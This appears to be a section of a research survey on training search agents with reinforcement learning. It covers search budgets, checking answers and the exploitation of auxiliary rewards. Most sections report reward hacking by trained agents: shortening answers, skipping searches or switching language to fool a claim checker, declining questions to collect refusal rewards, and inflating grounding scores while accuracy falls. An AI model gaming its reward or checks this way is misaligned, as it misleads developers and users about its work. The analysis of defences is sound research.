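*One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, September 2026) trains one agent under many search limits. The limit starts at five searches and falls to one over the first 100 steps, after which training concentrates on the limits where the agent does worst. Correct answers earn a bonus that grows with the share of allowed searches left unused and shrinks if other correct rollouts in the group used fewer searches. The bonus also scales with the group's success rate. If only one rollout in eight is correct, the bonus has an eighth of its full weight, so a lucky guess on a hard question earns little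 extra.

Scaling the bonus this way seems to help. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a 4-billion-parameter agent scored 37.5% with the scaled bonus, 35.4% with the bonus always at full weight, and 34.8% with no bonus. Dividing accuracy by the reported number of correct answers per search gives about 1.1 searches per question with the scaled bonus and 1.5 with none. So, at least on this test set, an agent can search less and still become more accurate.

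Sun and colleagues also looked for harm from stopping early. The full agent was right on 417 questions that the agent without the bonus got wrong. The reverse happened on 77 questions, and in 41 of these the full agent had searches left. This is reassuring, but the comparison can't detect questions where both agents stopped too soon. A search limit also doesn't measure what an agent knows, since an agent with one search left and two facts to find has to guess or decline regardless of its knowledge.

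| Method | What it measures | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SAAS | Two of four closed-book answers correct | Guesses often pass, and search may still be more reliable |
| Chen and colleagues' method | One of eight closed-book answers correct | One lucky guess counts as knowledge |
| β-GRPO | Lowest token probability in the queries | A confident query can rest on a false memory |
| KbPO | Closed-book success rate and retrieval quality | The success rate goes out of date during training |
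| Varied search limits | Accuracy within a limit | A correct guess counts as an efficient answer |

#### False memories and changed facts

A confident false memory is easy to detect during training if the method compares closed-book answers with a reference, but much harder to detect in use, where there is no reference. If a model wrongly recalls George III every time, neither its confidence nor the consistency of its answers would reveal the mistake. The agent has to generalize from the training questions on which its memory proved reliable.

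Changed facts are a problem even during training, because the reference answer can be out of date too. Suppose a question asks who leads a company, and the model and the reference both name someone who has since left. SAAS would label the question as needing no search and penalize the agent for searching. Most of these studies search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so their tests can't detect this error, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't test adaptation over time. Li and colleagues describe R1-Searcher++, a method that rewrites retrieved facts as if the model had recalled them. It trains the model on the result to reduce later searches, which works only while the facts stay true.

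### Answers that users can't check

The main objection to answering without a search is that the user has no source to check, even when the answer is correct. A document lets the user see where a claim comes from, how old it is and whether it answers the question. Without one, the user has to trust the model or do the search themselves. Feng and colleagues use the term "spurious correctness" for correct answers that an agent reaches through invented reasoning or lucky guesses. A user who sees only the answer can't distinguish these from answers reached through sound reasoning.

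The error rates give this objection some force. Wu, Zhang and colleagues split rollouts into steps and found that, in steps without a search, the information agents produced was wrong 34% of the time for Search-R1 and 63% for R1-Searcher. Some of these may be errors of reasoning that a search wouldn't have fixed. But the agents also misjudged in the other direction and searched needlessly, since Search-R1 could have answered correctly from memory in 27.7% of its search steps and R1-Searcher in 20.2%.

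How reliable a model must be to skip a search also depends on whether the user can check the answer. Two correct answers out of four may be enough for a training label, but few people would accept a 50% error rate from a source they can't verify. An error on a quiz question does little harm, but for a drug dose or a legal deadline, a search is worthwhile even if the model is right 95% of the time.

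An agent could also answer from memory and then search once for a passage that confirms the answer. This saves only the searches after the first, but it gives the user something to check and may reveal that a fact has changed. The answer would fail a test of evidence reliance because it wouldn't depend on the passage, but a user who only wants to verify the answer just needs a passage that supports it. Cheng and colleagues found in a human evaluation that searching alone doesn't guarantee that support.

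## How added rewards are exploited in turn

The rewards meant to keep agents reading their documents are also proxies, so an agent can learn to look well grounded or suitably modest without giving better answers. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about one author's training runs on a small budget, describes a search agent whose reward kept rising while its answers got worse.

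### A five-part reward

Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia, at first rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy levelled off below the published results for a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model. Verma then added four terms to the reward:

$$R = F_1 + w_g\,G - w_c\,C - w_r\,D - w_a\,V$$

G measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the retrieved passages. C penalizes the number of tool calls, D penalizes queries that resemble one another, and V penalizes malformed calls.

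At step 500, exact match on held-out questions averaged 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50 and the grounding score about 88%, but exact match had fallen to 19.9%. Around step 1,302, the outputs reached the length limit and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

The agent probably stopped searching too early. Verma writes that it had learned to search a lot and to produce answers that looked grounded, but the logged figure at step 1,000 is about one query per question. That figure also fits the reward better, since C and D both penalize further searches and an agent can raise G by copying words from whatever the first search returns.

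The fall in exact match may be partly due to chance. Early in the project, Verma tested on only about 36 questions per data set. If these figures come from such tests on six data sets, the standard error of the 6.9-point drop is about 4 points.

### Why changing the weights isn't enough

The agent can earn the behavioural terms whether or not its answer is correct. Suppose that thorough searching gives an average F1 of 0.45 and a behavioural score of 0.3, while a single quick search gives an F1 of 0.40 and a behavioural score of 0.6. With weight w on the behavioural score, the quick search earns more when

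$$0.40 + 0.6\,w > 0.45 + 0.3\,w, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > 0.17$$

Lowering w to 0.1 makes thorough searching the better strategy again. But another habit that raises the behavioural score by 0.3 and lowers F1 by only 0.02 would still increase the total reward, because 0.1 × 0.3 is more than 0.02. Only setting w to zero rules out every such trade, and that removes the behavioural terms.

Verma's conclusion that new weights merely move the problem is a little too strong, because a small weight w on the behavioural score limits the damage. If that score lies between 0 and 1, the strategy with the highest reward has an average F1 at most w below the best achievable. This limit applies to the reward but not to each GRPO update, because normalization cancels w in groups where all the answers have the same F1.

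### The correctness gate

Verma's remedy was a correctness gate, a rule that pays the behavioural terms only to the extent that the answer is correct. If A is the weighted sum of the four behavioural terms, the new reward is

$$R = F_1 + g(F_1)\,A, \qquad g(F_1) = F_1 \times \sigma(F_1), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The factor F1 sets the gate to zero when the answer is completely wrong. The sigmoid σ has little effect, since it rises only from 0.5 to 0.731 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The table compares the two rewards for A = 0.5.

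| F1 | σ(F1) | Gate | Summed reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.311 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.50 | 1.37 |

With the gate, a completely wrong answer earns nothing for good behaviour. Verma prefers a smooth gate to one that is either open or shut, partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward, so that doesn't help here. A smooth gate gives near misses some credit for good behaviour, which may help an agent that is seldom exactly right, but this means some wrong answers get credit too. For example, when the reference is "20 June 1837", the answer "21 June 1837" has an F1 of 0.67, which opens the gate 60% as wide as the correct date does.

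The gate makes it harder to trade accuracy for behaviour, but not impossible. In the example above, suppose that every answer is either completely right or completely wrong and that behaviour is the same in both cases. The quick search then earns more when

$$0.40\,(1 + 0.731 \times 0.6\,w) > 0.45\,(1 + 0.731 \times 0.3\,w)$$

The break-even weight rises from 0.17 to about 0.65. Above that weight, the agent still gains by answering fewer questions correctly and collecting more behavioural reward on those it gets right.

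#### What the gate leaves open

If nearly all answers are wrong, the gate withholds nearly every sufficiency reward. An agent that answers 5% of questions correctly and makes five attempts at each will have no correct answer in 77% of its groups. If those answers also share no words with the reference, every gated reward is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. An ungated sufficiency reward could still distinguish the attempts that found the evidence from those that didn't. In this situation, Verma recommends starting with worked examples, partial credit or easier questions, and adding the gate later.

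The gate also switches off penalties, so a wrong answer after twenty repetitive searches is penalized no more than a wrong answer after one. In a later chapter on agents that fill in web forms, Verma keeps the penalties for invalid actions and loops outside the gate.

The gate by itself also does not stop an agent from answering from memory. A correct answer without a search still receives the full F1 reward of 1. Searching adds 0.731 times the grounding reward minus the search penalties, so it increases the total reward only if the grounding reward exceeds the penalties.

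### Verma's ablations

Verma retrained the agent with parts of the final method removed and recorded how far each run got. The final method also includes Clip-Cov, which limits the updates that would most reduce the variety of the model's output.

| Change | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F1 only | Stopped near step 600 | Excessive searching and collapse |
| Terms summed without a gate | Finished | No collapse, but worse results |
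| No Clip-Cov | Finished | No collapse, but unstable, with worse multi-hop results |
| Gate with a fixed weight | Finished | Worst of these first four runs |
| No grounding reward | Ran out of memory near step 618 | Grounding seemed essential, but no final result |
| No search penalty | Paused near step 250 | None |
| No penalty for repeated queries | Not yet run | None |

When trained on F1 alone, the agent issued many redundant queries, and its accuracy didn't improve. Yet Verma also writes that earlier agents trained on F1 answered from memory when they should have searched. Without search counts for these runs, it is hard to tell whether the setup changed the behaviour or the agents searched too much on some questions and too little on others.

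The run without a gate weakens the case that the gate prevents collapse. Training with the summed reward collapsed originally, but it did not in this later comparison, which presumably used Clip-Cov. Verma therefore credits the gate with improving results, but not with preventing collapse.

#### How much weight these runs can bear

Verma tested the final agent twice on 500 questions per data set and got averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma does not resolve the discrepancy in the book. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall that Verma presents as the clearest case of reward hacking, so details of the test setup could affect scores as much as reward hacking does.

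Verma also estimates that the standard deviation of results across otherwise identical training runs is about 5 points. Establishing a 6.9-point difference between two methods would take eight or nine runs of each, according to the book's formula. The reward ablations appear to use one run each.

The gated agent didn't clearly beat agents trained with a plain answer reward, either. In Verma's comparison with published results, it averaged 28.2% exact match over six data sets, while the smaller Search-R1 model averaged 33.9%. Their training setups differed, so this doesn't show that the gate did harm. Verma's runs are good evidence that an agent can collect behavioural rewards while its accuracy falls, and they suggest possible reasons. They can't show how common this is or how much a gate helps.

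### Medical claim checkers

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, tested another reward of this kind in May 2026. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions after searching a collection of abstracts and textbooks. A checker split each answer into claims and labelled each claim as supported by the retrieved text, contradicted by it or neutral. The reward was

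$$R = B\,(1 + \phi) + P$$

where B is a base score for the answer, φ is the average verdict of the checker and P is a penalty for missing or very short answers. A supported claim counts +1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5, each multiplied by the checker's confidence.

The checker gives no usable signal if it returns the same verdict for every claim. An 8-billion-parameter medical model that scored each possible label by its log-probability labelled 97–99% of claims neutral, so φ was always close to 0, although a version of the same model had reached 81% accuracy on a standard test. This was partly because the software cut off the evidence after 256 tokens. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the share of claims labelled as supported from zero to 35.7%. A much smaller classifier trained on clinical text found support for 54.0% of claims without this change.

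GPT-4o-mini found support for 86.1%, but the agent learned to exploit it. Ji and colleagues responded with one countermeasure after another.

| Countermeasures in place | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| None | Shortened its answers to 130 characters on average, from 394 |
| Penalty for short answers | Wrote 216 characters, but didn't search on 98% of questions |
| Also a bonus of 0.1 for searching | Searched on 96.6% of questions, but wrote only 141 characters |
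| Also limits on searches and turns | Wrote 64.4% of its answers in Chinese |
| Also an instruction to use English | Stopped writing in Chinese |

A short answer contains fewer claims that the evidence could contradict. Skipping the search may have earned reward for a similar reason, since without retrieved text nothing can contradict the answer. Writing in Chinese made contradictions less likely because the checker's prompt was in English.

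These results are relevant to correctness gates because the reward already multiplied the checker's verdict by the base score. Ji and colleagues chose this form to stop a well-supported wrong answer from earning much. But the gate hardly closed. The base score consists of exact match (58%), F1 (25%) and a score for length and format (17%). The reference answers are often over 500 characters long, so an exact match is very unlikely, and F1 was only about 0.2. A typical base score is then

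$$0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.17 \times 1 = 0.22$$

and more than three-quarters of it comes from length and format. An answer of 80 characters gets full marks for length, so the agent could shorten its answers a great deal without closing the gate. A gate needs a measure of correctness that separates right answers from wrong ones, and word overlap with a long reference answer does this poorly.

Halving the weight of the checker's verdict didn't help. GPT-4o-mini still found support for 74.3% of claims, and answer quality fell from 0.591 to 0.547 on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a physician's answer.

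Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal works better than a strong one, because the agent trained with the small classifier scored 0.600 and didn't go through the same series of shortcuts. The difference from 0.591 is too small to support this. They trained each version only once, and the agent trained with a checker that gave almost no signal scored 0.599. Switching the checker's reward off in a separate run should have had about the same effect, but that agent scored 0.576. The search counts also weaken the conclusion, because the agent trained with the small classifier made no searches on MEDIQA, a test set of 85 questions.

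The strength of the signal alone doesn't explain the gaming either. With a different 4-billion-parameter model, the same small classifier labelled 85.3% of claims as supported, about as many as GPT-4o-mini had. Yet the agent didn't end up taking these shortcuts. Ji and colleagues suggest that a smaller model can find fewer shortcuts.

### Paying for "I don't know"

An agent that has found no evidence should be able to say so, but a reward for admitting ignorance is easy to earn. *BAPO* tests several versions of such a reward with a 3-billion-parameter search agent. The simplest gives 0.5 for every "I don't know". Answering then earns more than declining only when the expected F1 is above 0.5, and this model answers fewer than half of the test questions correctly. After training, it declined 53.1% of them.

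A stricter version rewards refusal only when none of the eight rollouts for a question is correct. The agent can still exploit this because the condition depends on its own attempts. If it declines more often, fewer groups contain a correct answer, so more of its refusals are rewarded.

The full method therefore switches the reward off in two situations. Early in training, the reward is off unless refusals fall below 5%, so that the agent first learns to solve the questions. Once validation accuracy stops improving, the reward comes on except for questions where the eight rollouts give at least four different answers. The method treats such variety as a sign that the agent is still exploring.

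| When "I don't know" earns 0.5 | Declined | Correct, all questions | Correct, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| Always | 53.1 | 30.6 | 62.4 |
| If no rollout is correct | 35.2 | 37.8 | 56.0 |
| Same, but mostly off early in training | 20.4 | 43.3 | 52.0 |
| Same, and off when answers vary | 16.8 | 44.8 | 52.8 |

*Percent, averaged over four test sets.*

Giving the reward only when no rollout is correct raised accuracy the most, by 7.2 points, and delaying the reward added another 5.5. The rule about varied answers added 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. The final agent answers almost as many questions correctly as one trained without the reward, and it gives fewer wrong answers.

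The BAPO agent still declines too often. For each model size, *BAPO* reports that an ordinary GRPO agent, given five attempts at each declined question, could answer about a quarter of them. Five attempts make this a generous test of what the BAPO agent could have answered, but some refusals were clearly unnecessary.

The study's own summary score, "reliability", combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on answered ones, and it would have hidden much of the abuse. The agent that declined more than half of the questions scored 44.8, close to the ordinary GRPO agent's 45.1, although the ordinary agent answered nearly 50% more questions correctly.

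### Citations that only look independent

Several pages that repeat the same press release can look like independent confirmation. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from a commercial search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the agent had cited several pages that came from too few independent origins. A reward for the number of citations, or for support from each cited page, would have accepted these answers.

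In October 2026, they proposed a reward that looks for this. A judge model goes through up to six checks and stops at the first failure:

1. The main claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two documents support it.
3. The support comes from at least two independent origins.
4. The answer notices any conflict between the documents.
5. It describes the agreement or the conflict accurately.
6. If there is a conflict, it gives more weight to the more authoritative, recent and consistent sources.

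The label is the number of the failed check, or 7 if the answer passes them all. The reward is (label − 1)/6. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained for this task correctly labeled 83.9% of 1,160 test cases.

Zhao and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with this reward alone. The search results were fixed in advance, so the model learned only how to write the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in training, labeled the model's answers to 512 questions before and after. The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of labels between 5 and 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

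Much of the gain came from learning to cite at all. Before training, 186 answers failed the first check, and afterwards 20 did. Among the answers that passed, the average label rose from 3.88 to 4.32. This smaller improvement probably understates what the model learned, because the later average includes many answers that would have failed the check before training.

The score can also rise without any real improvement. If all the documents that support a claim have one origin, no honest answer can get a label above 3. Zhao and colleagues call this limit the "honest ceiling". A higher label means either that the judge made a mistake or that the model learned to present copies as independent confirmation. Counting labels above the ceiling before and after training would help show how much of the gain is false, which the average label can't show.

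A judge can also learn the wrong cues. In an early version of the training data, about 81% of the answers that failed the sixth check used emphatic or absolute language. A judge trained on this data might have penalized tone instead of the choice of sources, and an agent could then have raised its score by sounding more cautious. Zhao and colleagues required a neutral tone in later data to prevent this.

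The experiment tested only grounding, and the reward doesn't measure whether the answer is true. An agent could choose its sources carefully and still give a wrong answer if the documents are wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend combining the reward with a correctness check.

### Comparing the defences

The table compares a sum, a correctness gate and a decaying weight on the same four rollouts. The added term is a sufficiency reward with a weight of 0.3. For the decaying weight, the table uses 2% of that value, which is the level He and colleagues' schedule reaches by the end of a 400-step run.

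| Rollout | Sum | Gate | Sum after decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, sufficient evidence | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Correct answer worked out from sufficient evidence | 1.30 | 1.22 | 1.01 |
| Correct from memory, no search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct from memory, after a search that confirms it | 1.30 | 1.22 | 1.01 |

The gate and the decay both remove nearly all the reward for a wrong answer with good evidence. The gate keeps most of the incentive to search on questions the agent can answer, whereas the decay eventually removes that incentive too. Under all three, an agent that recalls the answer and then confirms it receives the same reward as one that worked it out from the documents, so none of them can replace a test of whether the agent relies on the evidence.

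Unlike a gated reward, a decaying one can help while the agent is still getting most answers wrong. Under GRPO, however, normalization cancels the decay factor whenever every answer in a group has the same F1, so in those groups the sufficiency reward has as much influence at the end of training as at the start. He and colleagues' filter removes most of these groups. Their finished agent still searched more than twice per question, so the decay didn't stop it from searching in that run.

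Switching a reward term off adaptively can protect early learning without a fixed timetable. *BAPO* provides the most direct evidence for any of these defences, because its ablation measured the overused behaviour as well as accuracy. Without the two switches, refusals rose from 16.8% to 35.2%. But someone has to know in advance which behaviour the agent will overuse and choose a threshold for it. In the medical study, a rule based on answer length would have missed the shift to Chinese.

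Auditors don't need to predict the shortcut so exactly, provided they read the rollouts or measure several kinds of behaviour. Verma recommends recording every query, document and reward term, and found that in some later runs the reward fell about 15 steps after the number of turns per question jumped. But an audit only helps developers decide when to stop the run or change the reward, and doesn't itself change what the agent gains from a shortcut.

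The auditor also has to be independent of the reward. Ji and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both as a training reward and to measure how well the evidence supported the answers, so an agent that learned to fool it would have looked well grounded in the results. Zhao and colleagues used a different model as the auditor, which guards against quirks of the training judge. But both judges followed the same six checks, so an answer that exploits a gap in those checks could pass both judges. Altering the documents and seeing whether the answer changes, as Cheng and colleagues did, is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on how convincing the answer looks to a judge.
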